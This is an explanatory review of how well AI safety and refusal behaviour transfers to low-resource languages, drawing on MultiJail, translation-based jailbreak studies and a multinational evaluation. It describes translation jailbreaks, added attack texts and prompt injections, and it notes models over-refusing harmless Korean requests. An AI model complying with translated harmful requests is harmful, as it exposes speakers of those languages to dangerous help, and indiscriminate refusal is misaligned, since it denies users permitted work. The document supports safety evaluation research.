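# Transfer of safety and value behaviour into low-resource languages

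## How models learn safe behaviour, and in which languages

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train their models to hold conversations, decline certain requests and follow stated values. As far as published data show, most of the training examples for this behaviour are in English, while people use the models in hundreds of other languages. Good behaviour in Yoruba or Tajik therefore depends largely on cross-lingual transfer, where behaviour learned in one language appears in another without separate training. Researchers have been measuring the extent of this transfer since 2023.

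### From raw text to refusals

Training begins with pre-training, in which the developer gathers an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts each next piece of the text well. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives billions of web pages. The guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that the result is a statistical map of human language, chiefly of the languages that are well represented in the training text. At this stage, the model continues whatever text it receives and has no consistent tendency to refuse anything.

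Safety training comes afterwards and teaches the model to decline harmful requests and follow stated values. It usually starts with people or other models writing good responses to a range of prompts, including polite refusals, which the model learns to imitate. These examples don't show the model which answers to avoid, so developers add preference comparisons. Suppose a user asks how to secretly read a partner's private messages. In the preferred answer, the model declines and offers to talk through the worry behind the request, while in the rejected answer it recommends hidden monitoring software. A preference dataset contains thousands of such records, each with a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y<sub>w</sub>* and a rejected answer *y<sub>l</sub>*.

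There are two common ways to train on these pairs, and Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, describe both. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score *r(x, y)*. The usual assumption is that the scores predict people's choices like this:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y_w) - r(x,\,y_l))}}$$

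If two answers have equal scores, people are equally likely to pick either, and a lead of two points means that they pick the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. Once the reward model fits the recorded choices, it scores answers written by the main model, and training shifts the main model towards the kinds of answer that score well. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the main model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A model can also produce the pairs in place of human labellers. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own drafts against a list of written principles, and each draft and its revision can form a pair.

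The formula doesn't refer to any language, but a reward model trained only on English pairs has to extrapolate when it scores an answer in Hausa. Direct preference optimisation on English pairs changes the probability of a Hausa answer only through whatever the two languages share inside the model. Preference data is noisy even in English. When Djuhera and colleagues checked five open preference datasets with an independent reward model, its scores matched the recorded preference in only 70–80% of pairs in four of them.

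### How much of the data is English

English's share of the web depends on what is counted. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, sampled 100,000 Common Crawl documents and found that 43% were in English. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, report that English accounts for 42.1% of Common Crawl pages but 18.5% of the world's speakers, while Chinese accounts for 5.6% of pages and 14.3% of speakers. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) counts sites instead of pages and puts English at 49.5% in August 2026. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* gives a much lower estimate, with English at about 20% of web pages and Chinese at 19%. The Common Crawl figures are the most relevant to language models because developers draw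 on that archive.

The text that models train on seems to contain an even larger share of English. Developers rarely publish the language mix, so Takase and Honda estimated it by having each model generate 100,000 passages without a prompt and identifying the language of each one. This method assumes that unprompted output roughly matches the language proportions of the training text.

| Source of text | English | Chinese | All languages outside Common Crawl's top ten |
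|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl sample | 43.0% | 4.1% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4% | 22.8% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9% | 3.1% | 7.5% |

The last column matters most for small languages because it includes all text in Yoruba, Hausa, Swahili and Tajik, along with Arabic, Korean and Polish. The percentages are rough. A check against Llama 2, whose language mix Meta published, showed that the method ranks languages fairly well (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80), but not that it estimates each share accurately. The models are open-weight releases from 2024 and 2025, and no comparable estimate exists for the largest commercial systems.

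Safety data are similarly skewed towards English. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving model safety and found that 113 (78.5%) were only in English and ten were only in Chinese. One dataset covered 106 languages by automatic translation from English, and the other 143 together covered 31. English makes up 96–99% of the text in the general-purpose preference datasets that Djuhera and colleagues examined, except TuluDPO, where about 12% is in other languages.

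Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own questions, are a counterexample. According to *mR3* (2025), a release of 140,000 of these votes spans 126 languages and is only 52% English, and the next most common languages are Polish, Russian and Chinese. But the votes record which answer people liked, and probably few of them concern refusals.

A safety dataset may list a language but contain little good material in it. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited how well 21 resources cover Hausa, Swahili and French. They found no natively written material on self-harm or sexual content in either Hausa or Swahili. One pipeline put both languages through the same translation steps, but part of the Hausa output fell below the pipeline's own quality threshold, while the Swahili output passed comfortably.

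### The imbalance in safety research

Safety research is skewed towards English, as the data is. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 300 papers with "safe" or "safety" in their abstracts, published from 2020 to 2024 at conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They discarded the 28% that were not about safety and recorded by hand which languages each remaining paper studied. There were 5 more English-only papers than all others combined in 2020, and 83 more in 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English.

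The gap widened mostly because the field grew much larger without becoming more multilingual. By the review's yearly counts, English-only work made up about 76% of the papers in 2023 and 77% in 2024. Smaller languages also tended to appear only in papers that covered many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in a single paper, which covered around 30 languages. Half of the English-only papers never mentioned that they had studied English, which makes it easy to read their results as applying to language models in general.

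The review's keyword search misses relevant papers that use other words, and the review leaves out machine-learning conferences, though Yong and colleagues chose the venues they searched because they expected them to be the most linguistically diverse. Their finding about developers is arguably more informative. Of 24 top-ranking models with a published system report, 20 had wide multilingual support, and only 5 of those reports described multilingual safety training and adversarial testing. A developer may do such work without reporting it, so 5 is a minimum.

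### What "low-resource" means

A low-resource language has little digital text, few labelled datasets and few language tools, however many people speak it. A high-resource language, such as English, Mandarin or French, has plenty of all three. The most common way to make this distinction precise comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes by how much raw text and labelled data they have. It measures raw text by the number of Wikipedia pages, and labelled data, meaning text that people have annotated for some task, by the number of datasets in two large catalogues.

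| Class | Data | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some raw text, almost no labelled data | Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Lao | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Abundant raw text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
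| 5 | Abundant data of both kinds | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Classes 0 to 2 contain 98% of the languages and about 2.3 billion speakers, but safety research covers few of these languages. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 papers on safety in languages other than English and found that 89.7% of the datasets included a class 5 language, while 7.7% included a class 0 language.

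*Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) found that datasets and tools are concentrated in institutional languages with many speakers. There are large exceptions, however. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) lists Yoruba, with 47 million native speakers, in resource class 2, below Belarusian, with 5.1 million, in class 3. Polish has fewer speakers than Yoruba but is in class 4. Tajik, with 8.4 million speakers, is in class 1 with Bashkir, which has about 1.1 million.

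The classes are a rough guide, and researchers define "low-resource" differently. Swahili, for example, is in class 2. It also counts as low-resource under the rule used by several safety benchmarks, which includes any language with less than 0.1% of Common Crawl. But Onuoha and colleagues treat it as mid-resource, because developers can find noticeably more safety data for Swahili than for Hausa. Two studies that report results for "low-resource languages" can therefore cover quite different languages.

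### What might transfer

Three abilities learned from English training might transfer to other languages. The first is refusing harmful requests, which takes a fairly coarse judgement about the whole prompt. For requests such as help with a poisoning, the right response hardly varies between countries.

Another behaviour is judging a moral case, such as whether a son may stop supporting his ageing parents to study abroad. People in different communities answer this differently, so if a model gives the same verdict in every language, its judgement has transferred, but it isn't clear that this counts as success.

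Another ability is understanding a moral word, which means knowing which acts speakers of the language would apply it to. A model can understand an act fully and still misjudge whether a native speaker would use a particular word of blame for it. Good results on one of these abilities are weak evidence about the others, and refusal rates in particular provide very little evidence about whether a model understands moral vocabulary.

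It is reasonable to expect some transfer, because a model uses one set of parameters for every language and evidently doesn't need to learn many skills afresh in each. Takase and Honda report that a Gemma 3 model solved 96.0% of a set of school mathematics problems in English and 84.4% in Swahili. The model probably didn't learn most of its arithmetic from the small amount of Swahili in its training text. Refusal may transfer in a similar way. Ivanova summarises earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who computed a "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's internal states on harmful and harmless requests. They found that the direction from English also controlled refusal in many other languages.

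Models comply with harmful requests more often in many low-resource languages. One possible reason is that, as Wang and colleagues also found, models often separate harmful from harmless requests poorly outside English. A refusal mechanism is of little use if the model doesn't recognise the request as harmful. Yong and colleagues note that training against toxic or biased output transfers quite well between languages but refusal training does not, and they list the reason as an open question. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and attribute safety failures in these languages to uneven pre-training text, too little preference data from native speakers and poor transfer of safety representations, among other causes.

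Cultural knowledge may transfer between languages less well than arithmetic. Takase and Honda compared models trained on varying amounts of Japanese text. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge questions in Japanese rose with the total amount of training across all languages, but scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the amount of training on Japanese text. The study covered only one language, the fit was loose, and the tests did not measure safety. Still, if moral judgement depends on local knowledge more than refusal does, it would probably transfer less well than refusal.

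### Two separate obstacles

Most of the reasons above involve a lack of data, either too little text in the language or too little safety training in it. But vocabulary mismatch, where a moral word's standard translation covers different acts from the original, can occur however much text there is.

A language can be common in training data and still lack a close equivalent of an English moral term, as Mandarin shows. Takase and Honda estimate that Chinese makes up nearly 23% of Qwen 3's training text, and it is the most frequent language after English in the datasets that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed. Yet the usual Mandarin translation of "immoral" applies to a different set of acts than the English word does, according to psychological studies of how speakers use it. A language could also have a close equivalent of the English word but almost no text online.

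Translation is the cheapest remedy for missing data. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026), for instance, used a GPT-5 model to translate 3,000 records from UltraFeedback, an English preference dataset, into each of five languages, including Swahili and Bengali. This gives a model preference pairs in Swahili that it would otherwise lack, but each pair keeps the preference that a person or model assigned to the English original. Where that preference depends on a moral word, the translated pair applies the English judgement to the nearest Swahili term, whether or not Swahili speakers would use the term that way. More translated data would probably make the model more fluent and more willing to refuse in Swahili, but it could also teach the model to apply Swahili moral words to the wrong cases.

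## How often models refuse harmful requests in low-resource languages

The simplest way to measure how well refusal transfers is to give a model the same harmful requests in English and in another language and count the refusals. Two teams did this in October 2023 with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and both found that it complied much more often in low-resource languages. On one of the two original test sets, the gap has since almost disappeared for most large commercial models, but studies of small open models, or of languages that researchers rarely test, still report gaps of 35 to 93 points.

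### The first measurements

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, took 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, an English test set, and put them into twelve languages with Google Translate. They gave each version to GPT-4, translated the answers back into English and labelled each one by hand as compliance, refusal or unclear. An unclear answer might be nonsense, or GPT-4 might simply name the language or translate the request. These are the results for English, the four low-resource languages and three others:

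| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |

People usually quote a different number from this study, 79%, which isn't the rate for any one language. It is the share of the 520 instructions that GPT-4 answered in at least one of the four low-resource languages. If GPT-4 refused an instruction in Zulu, Hmong and Guarani but answered it in Scottish Gaelic, the instruction counted as answered. The plain average of the four languages is 35%. If GPT-4's failures in the four languages were independent of each other, the combined figure would be

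$$1 - (1-0.531)(1-0.431)(1-0.289)(1-0.160) \approx 0.84$$

so 79% is roughly what four separate tries at these rates should produce.

The combined figure of 79% is a reasonable estimate of how often a determined attacker could succeed by trying one language after another. For someone who asks once, in Zulu, the rate is 53%. Comparing 79% with the 1% for English is somewhat unfair, because the English figure comes from a single try per instruction. Yong and colleagues applied the same rule to four mid-resource and four high-resource languages and got 22% and 11%. Those figures are a fairer comparison, and the difference is still large.

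The table also shows that a refusal gap can be much larger than the increase in harmful answers. GPT-4's refusal rate was 94 percentage points lower in Hmong than in English, but its compliance rate was only 28 points higher, because unclear answers replaced most of the refusals.

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a test set that later studies have reused heavily. It contains 315 harmful English prompts, 300 from an Anthropic dataset of attempts to provoke bad behaviour and 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Native speakers translated the prompts into nine languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl into high-resource (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), medium-resource (Arabic, Korean and Thai) and low-resource (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese).

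Deng and colleagues distinguished two kinds of user. An ordinary user asks a harmful question in their own language and gets an answer without trying to defeat any safeguard. A deliberate attacker adds a text written to make the model ignore its safety training. For ordinary users, the compliance rates were:

| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
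| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

Speakers of the low-resource languages were about three times as likely to receive a harmful answer as speakers of the high-resource ones. Rates varied a lot between languages, and ChatGPT's rate in Bengali was 28%. When attackers added an attack text to their requests, GPT-4 complied 28% of the time in English and 41% on average in the other nine languages, and the resource tier made relatively little difference. Deng and colleagues suggest that the added text was the main influence on the model's decision. They also found that GPT-4 complied with 79.05% of the attackers' requests in at least one language. The similarity to the other study's 79.04% is a coincidence, because that study didn't add an attack text.

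GPT-4's average in low-resource languages was 35% in one study and 10% in the other, although both used the same version of the model. The choice of languages probably explains most of the difference. The first study's average is higher because it includes Zulu and Scottish Gaelic, which MultiJail leaves out. The two studies' rates are close for Bengali (13.3% and 12.7%), which the first counts as mid-resource and the second as low-resource, and for Chinese (2.7% and 3.5%).

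### MultiJail on newer models

Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) reran MultiJail on 13 newer models in May 2026, as a side experiment in *ROK-FORTRESS*, a study of Korean and American security threats. They collected 81,900 prompt-response pairs. For each model, they subtracted the compliance rate in the high-resource tier, which in their version includes English, from the rate in the low-resource tier (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). A positive number means the model complies with harmful requests more often in the low-resource languages.

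| Model | Developer | Low-resource minus high-resource, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | −1.5 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | −1.5 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | −1.1 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | +0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Google | +0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | +2.8 |
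| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | +8.8 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | LG | +9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | +17.4 |

By the same definition, the 2023 results give a gap of about 7 points for GPT-4 and 11.5 for ChatGPT. Most of the newer models have far smaller gaps. The median is −0.1, and the average without the bottom three is about −0.2. But Mistral Large 3 has a slightly larger gap than GPT-4 had in 2023.

Lee and colleagues write that the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have gaps within 1 point, but they report a gap of +2.8 for Gemini 3 Pro. That gap may be due to chance. MultiJail has 945 prompts in the low-resource tier and 1,260 in the high-resource tier, counting English, so for a model that complies with about 10% of them, chance alone could move the difference by roughly 2.5 points in either direction. Most of the small gaps in the table are therefore indistinguishable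 from zero, Gemini's is borderline, and the three largest are much too big to be due to chance.

The significance tests in the rerun are of little use. They give p = 0.24 for the overall difference between the tiers (24.5% against 22.2%), but chance would be very unlikely to produce a difference that large across this many responses if they were treated as independent. The tests also mark Qwen's −1.5 as significant and Llama 3.1's +17.4 as not significant, which is hard to explain. The number of pairs is exactly twice what 13 models and 3,150 prompts would produce, and the write-up doesn't explain why. It also describes all 13 models as releases from 2025 and 2026, although Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and EXAONE 3.5 came out in 2024. These problems don't change the broad pattern, but they are a reason not to rank models by differences of a point or so.

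A model with a small gap or no gap can still be unsafe, because it may answer many harmful requests in English too. The 13 models together complied with 22.2% of requests in the high-resource tier, while GPT-4 complied with about 3% in 2023. Stricter scoring may account for some of the increase.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that some models comply with harmful requests more often in English than in low-resource languages. They ran MultiJail on 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, mostly the smaller and faster versions. They tested each model at up to four settings for how randomly it chooses words, making 61 configurations, and collected ten answers to every prompt from each configuration, 1.9 million in total. In 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest compliance rate of all ten languages.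 These included all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok models, whose compliance rates averaged 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok complied less often in Bengali because it failed to understand the requests. They found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of its responses, and after they corrected for these, its compliance rate was still 6 to 9 points higher in English than in each low-resource language. The only other configurations that complied most often in English were all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's five. OpenAI's models often followed the older pattern, complying most in Swahili or Javanese, though their overall compliance rates were only 4–7%.

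The count of 22 overstates the independent evidence, because configurations of the same model behave much alike. With one configuration per model, English was worst for 6 of the 16 models. Even so, the results suggest that the direction of the gap depends a good deal on the developer. Answers also varied more between repeated tries in low-resource languages than in English, so a study that collects one answer per prompt will measure those languages less precisely.

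### Large gaps in other tests

MultiJail doesn't include Somali, which has 15–20 million native speakers. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four small open models on 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali. The prompts come from AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, and Dahir, a native Somali speaker, checked the translations. In both languages, each model also received an English instruction to be "helpful, harmless, and honest".

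| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Refusal gap in points (95% interval) | Complied, English | Complied, Somali | Unclear, Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% | 93 (88–98) | 0% | 12% | 81% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% | 78 (68–87) | 17% | 4% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 25% | 71 (61–80) | 4% | 4% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% | 40 (31–50) | 0% | 10% | 30% |

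These refusal gaps are very large, and the intervals leave no doubt that they exist. But as with GPT-4 in Hmong, most of the lost refusals were replaced by unclear output, such as repetitive fragments or text in another language. Aya complied less often in Somali than in English, and no model's rate of harmful answers rose by more than 12 points.

Dahir then gave the models 50 harmless Somali prompts to see whether they could use the language. Gemma answered 32% of them helpfully, Llama and Aya 2%, and Qwen none. Aya also refused 34% of these prompts. Three of the four models could barely answer anything in Somali, harmful or not, so it is difficult to say what their refusal rates would be if they could use the language.

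Gemma was the best of the four models at Somali and refused the most harmful requests, but it also gave the most usable harmful answers. Of the 30 Somali responses across all models that counted as compliance, Dahir judged only nine to be coherent passages mainly in Somali, and all nine came from Gemma. A model's poor grasp of a language may therefore prevent some harm. If developers improve a model's Somali without improving its refusals, some of the unclear answers could become harmful ones.

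*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) covered more languages. It tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 385 AdvBench prompts, machine-translated into 17 languages besides English. Llama 3.1 8B complied with an average of about 8% of the prompts in the five high-resource languages and nearly 80% in the five lowest-resource ones. It complied with 100% in Yoruba, 98% in Scottish Gaelic and 97% in Zulu, which leaves an average of roughly 50% for the other two, Guarani and Javanese. In the five lowest-resource languages, Qwen 2.5 7B averaged about 55% and Aya Expanse 8B about 35%.

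A language's resource tier only loosely predicts how often models comply with harmful requests in that language. Swahili is one tier above Yoruba in this benchmark, yet Qwen complied with 96% of requests in Swahili and 75% in Yoruba. Aya complied with 95% of Swahili requests, far above its average for the lowest tier. Hindi is in the same tier as Swahili, and Llama complied with only 15% of Hindi requests.

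These compliance rates are probably too high, because Ifebi and colleagues counted an answer as compliant whenever their classifier didn't label it a refusal. They screened out answers that were very short, in the wrong language or full of invalid characters, but nonsense can pass all of those checks. Counting every non-refusal as compliance would raise Llama's rate in Dahir's Somali test from 12% to 93%. The Minionese figures are good evidence that refusals mostly disappear in Yoruba and Zulu, but much weaker evidence about how often a user would get working instructions for something harmful.

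The studies of Somali and of these 18 languages used only small open models. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested a commercial one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in four West African languages. Gemini refused about 90% of the English requests, 55% of those in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about 2 million speakers. Each rate comes from only 14 prompts, and Faruna gives no intervals. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error at a refusal rate of 50% is

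$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{14}} \approx 0.26$$

or about 26 points either way. The true rate for Igbo could therefore be anywhere from 24% to 76%. A single prompt changes a rate by 7 points, so the whole difference between Yoruba and Igala amounts to about three prompts. The drop from English to Igala is too big to put down to chance, while the drop to Yoruba is borderline.

Faruna ranks the languages by the share of English refusals that disappears, defined as one minus the ratio of the language's refusal rate to the English rate. The printed values, such as 0.35 for Yoruba and 0.55 for Igala, are instead the differences between the two rates. The formula gives 0.39 and 0.61. The ranking is the same either way, but the sample is too small to support it.

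A more serious problem is that the English prompts are blunt requests, while many of those in other languages pursue the same aim through role-play, folklore or historical fiction. Such framing can make a model more likely to answer in any language, so the measured gap combines the effects of language and framing. The software also recognised refusals mainly by English phrases, so it could have missed a refusal written in Hausa. Faruna's results don't give a usable estimate of the gap, but they are a good reason to run a larger test of Gemini in these languages.

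### Why the results differ

The tests that find large gaps mostly use different models from the tests that find almost none, and the clearest difference between the models is size. Llama 3.1 8B does badly in every test that includes it. It has the largest gap in the MultiJail rerun and in Somali, and the highest average for the lowest tier in Minionese. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are far larger, and neither Dahir nor Ifebi and colleagues tested anything comparable.

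Size is only a rough guide, however. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters and a gap of 8.8 points, while Gemma 2 9B, one of the smallest models in the rerun, has a gap of less than 1 point. The small commercial models that Zhang and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4.1 mini, also had fairly low compliance rates overall. The amount of safety training and the languages it covers probably matter at least as much as parameter count.

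A second experiment by Lee and colleagues fits this explanation. They gave 14 models short, plain harmful requests in English and Korean. The five closed commercial models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean on average, while the five open models from outside Korea complied 6 points more often. Korean has plenty of data, so this provides little direct evidence about low-resource languages, but the split between closed and open models is similar. Some of the extra caution in Korean is indiscriminate, since in the main part of the study some models refused up to about twice as many harmless requests in Korean as in English.

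Release date is another possible explanation, but it is hard to separate from size. The three models from 2024 in the MultiJail rerun are also its three smallest, and the open models in the Somali and Minionese tests are also small and from 2024. The gap for Meta's models fell from 17.4 points with Llama 3.1 8B to −1.1 with Llama 4, but Llama 4 is both newer and much bigger. Mistral Large 3 is also large and recent, yet its gap is not small. Separating the two effects would require testing recent small models in the same languages. This matters because small open models are cheap to run and developers build them into local products.

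The gap also depends on which languages are tested. Gemma 2 9B's gap is 0.7 points on MultiJail but 40 points in Somali. The first figure compares compliance and the second compares refusals, but Gemma's compliance rate also rose by 10 points in Somali. MultiJail's low-resource languages are all widely spoken, and Bengali alone has about 285 million native speakers. In 2023, GPT-4 complied with harmful requests far less often in Bengali than in Zulu. A gap of zero on MultiJail is therefore weak evidence that a model refuses as reliably in Zulu, Somali or Igala as in English, and even weaker evidence for languages with almost no digital data.

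But the languages can't be the whole explanation, because MultiJail and Minionese both include Swahili. Small open models complied with about 95% of the Swahili requests in Minionese, while most of the large models in the MultiJail rerun had no gap in a tier that includes Swahili. Even allowing for the generous counting in Minionese, the large models seem to have made real progress in at least the better-supported low-resource languages.

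Some of that progress might be specific to the test. MultiJail's prompts have been public since 2023, so developers could have trained on them, either deliberately or by accidentally collecting them with other web text. A model might then refuse those 315 requests in Swahili and still answer new harmful ones. There is no direct evidence that this happened. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern on a second test set, XSafety, but that has also been public since 2023. However, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Large 3 also came out after MultiJail and still have large gaps, so making the prompts public wasn't enough by itself to close the gap.

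The most useful missing test would give current large models new, matched requests in languages such as Zulu, Somali and Yoruba, and would count unclear answers separately. Faruna's study comes closest, but it has too few prompts and its framing differs between languages. Zhang and colleagues measured overall compliance rates of 3.5–11.8% on MultiJail for Google's Gemini models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Faruna's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to refuse 45–65% of the time. The available data can't show how much of this difference comes from the languages rather than the framing and scoring.

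Developers could run such a test more easily than anyone else, but the 2025 review of safety research found that few of their published model reports describe multilingual safety testing. Results for one model also can't be assumed to hold for its successors. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests, but says in its summary for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model gave undesirable responses "somewhat more often than recent Claude models". An overall rate can also hide a failure in a language with few test prompts. If Somali made up 1% of the prompts, complying with every harmful request in Somali would raise a model's overall compliance rate by at most 1 percentage point.

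## What distorts comparisons between languages

A refusal gap is the difference between a model's refusal rates in two languages, and measuring those rates takes several steps. Someone writes a prompt in English, a translator puts it into the other language, the model answers, and a judge labels the answer as safe, unsafe or refused. The judge is usually another language model, called an LLM judge. An error at any step can produce a false gap or hide a real one. English prompts need no translation, and LLM judges usually work best in English, so errors tend to affect the other language more.

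### A joint test in ten languages

In the months up to February 2025, AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results. The English set had 699 prompts, of which 251 were prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions. The rest concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes translated all or part of the set into each of nine languages, producing over 6,000 new prompts. An LLM judge, and then human annotators, labelled each answer as acceptable or not, and as a refusal or not. Where the two disagreed, the published safety rates use the human labels.

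The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and results in every language were within roughly 10–15% of the English result.

These averages hide much larger differences. In the Japanese institute's own tests, prompt injections succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages, falling below the best language by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. In Kiswahili (Swahili), the two models' scores differed by up to 31 points within a category, so how far scores fall in Kiswahili depends heavily on the model.

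The institutes used a single run per language and few annotators, with only one each for Farsi and Telugu. Both models are now old. The exercise is therefore better evidence about measurement than about current models.

### What translation changes

MultiJail should suffer less from bad translation than most test sets, because native speakers translated it. But when Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate all 945 of its Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts, the raters marked 40 as poor or unintelligible and another 66 as having noticeable problems, 11% in total. In Bengali, a request about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up, and another prompt has "medicine" in place of illegal drugs. In Chinese, a prompt about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it.

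This kind of mistranslation can shift the measured gap between languages in either direction. The Bengali question about warming up a car is harmless, so a good model should answer it. If a study counts everything except a refusal as compliance, it will record that answer as a failure in Bengali that doesn't occur in English. If the judge checks for harmful content instead, it will find none, and the model will look safer in Bengali than it is because the Bengali test contains fewer harmful requests. Smaller shifts in tone also matter. One English prompt in the joint test asked the model to "forge" handwriting, while the Malay version used the more neutral *menyalin*, "copy".

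Some problems are already present in the English prompts. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how harmful MultiJail's 315 prompts look, it rated 45 as harmless or mostly harmless. One is a question about how to stop criminals from using the user's credit card details. Refusing to answer such a prompt counts as safe, so indiscriminate caution in one language looks like good behaviour.

The law also varies between countries. In the joint test, the annotator of the Cantonese answers judged them by Canadian law, under which the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has expired, so a prompt about infringing it no longer tested anything. Even an accurate translation may not resemble what people write. The institutes used formal Farsi, but Farsi speakers may well write to a chatbot in informal Farsi, which is substantially different.

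### Answers that are neither safe nor harmful

In the joint test, one model gave over 75% of its answers to Telugu prompts in English. Both models sometimes mixed the two languages. Many answers contained invented material unrelated to the question, and the annotator labelled many of these harmless for that reason alone. The models very rarely said that they didn't understand Telugu, though the annotator thought this would have been the most appropriate reply to most prompts.

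Kiswahili answers had similar problems. The models sometimes repeated the prompt, answered a different question or switched to English. In some cases they gave part of the harmful information before refusing, whereas in English they only refused.

The Farsi answers were mostly on topic, though one model answered Farsi prompts in English 35% of the time. In 21 of 496 pairs of English and Farsi answers, the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi one was not, so models did at most about 4 percentage points worse in Farsi on these prompts. But the Farsi set left out prompt injections, the category in which models did worst overall.

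When many answers are unusable, the result can depend largely on how they are scored. In Dahir's Somali test, for example, Llama 3.1 8B's compliance rate is 93% if unclear answers count as compliance and 12% if they don't. Excluding them gives 63%, because 12 of the remaining 19 answers complied.

The rule matters much less for models that understand the language. When Zhang and colleagues corrected for Grok's few comprehension failures, its compliance rate in Javanese rose only from 15.4% to 16.1%.

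### Errors by the judge

The joint test compared the LLM judge's labels with those of human annotators in all ten languages:

| Language | Judge and humans disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| English, Cantonese, Malay, Kiswahili | 5% or less each |

The amount of data in a language doesn't predict these disagreement rates well. Japanese has far more data than Kiswahili but a much higher rate. The French figure probably consists mostly of disagreements about what counts as a refusal, because the French institute found that the judge and annotators agreed on acceptability 97% of the time.

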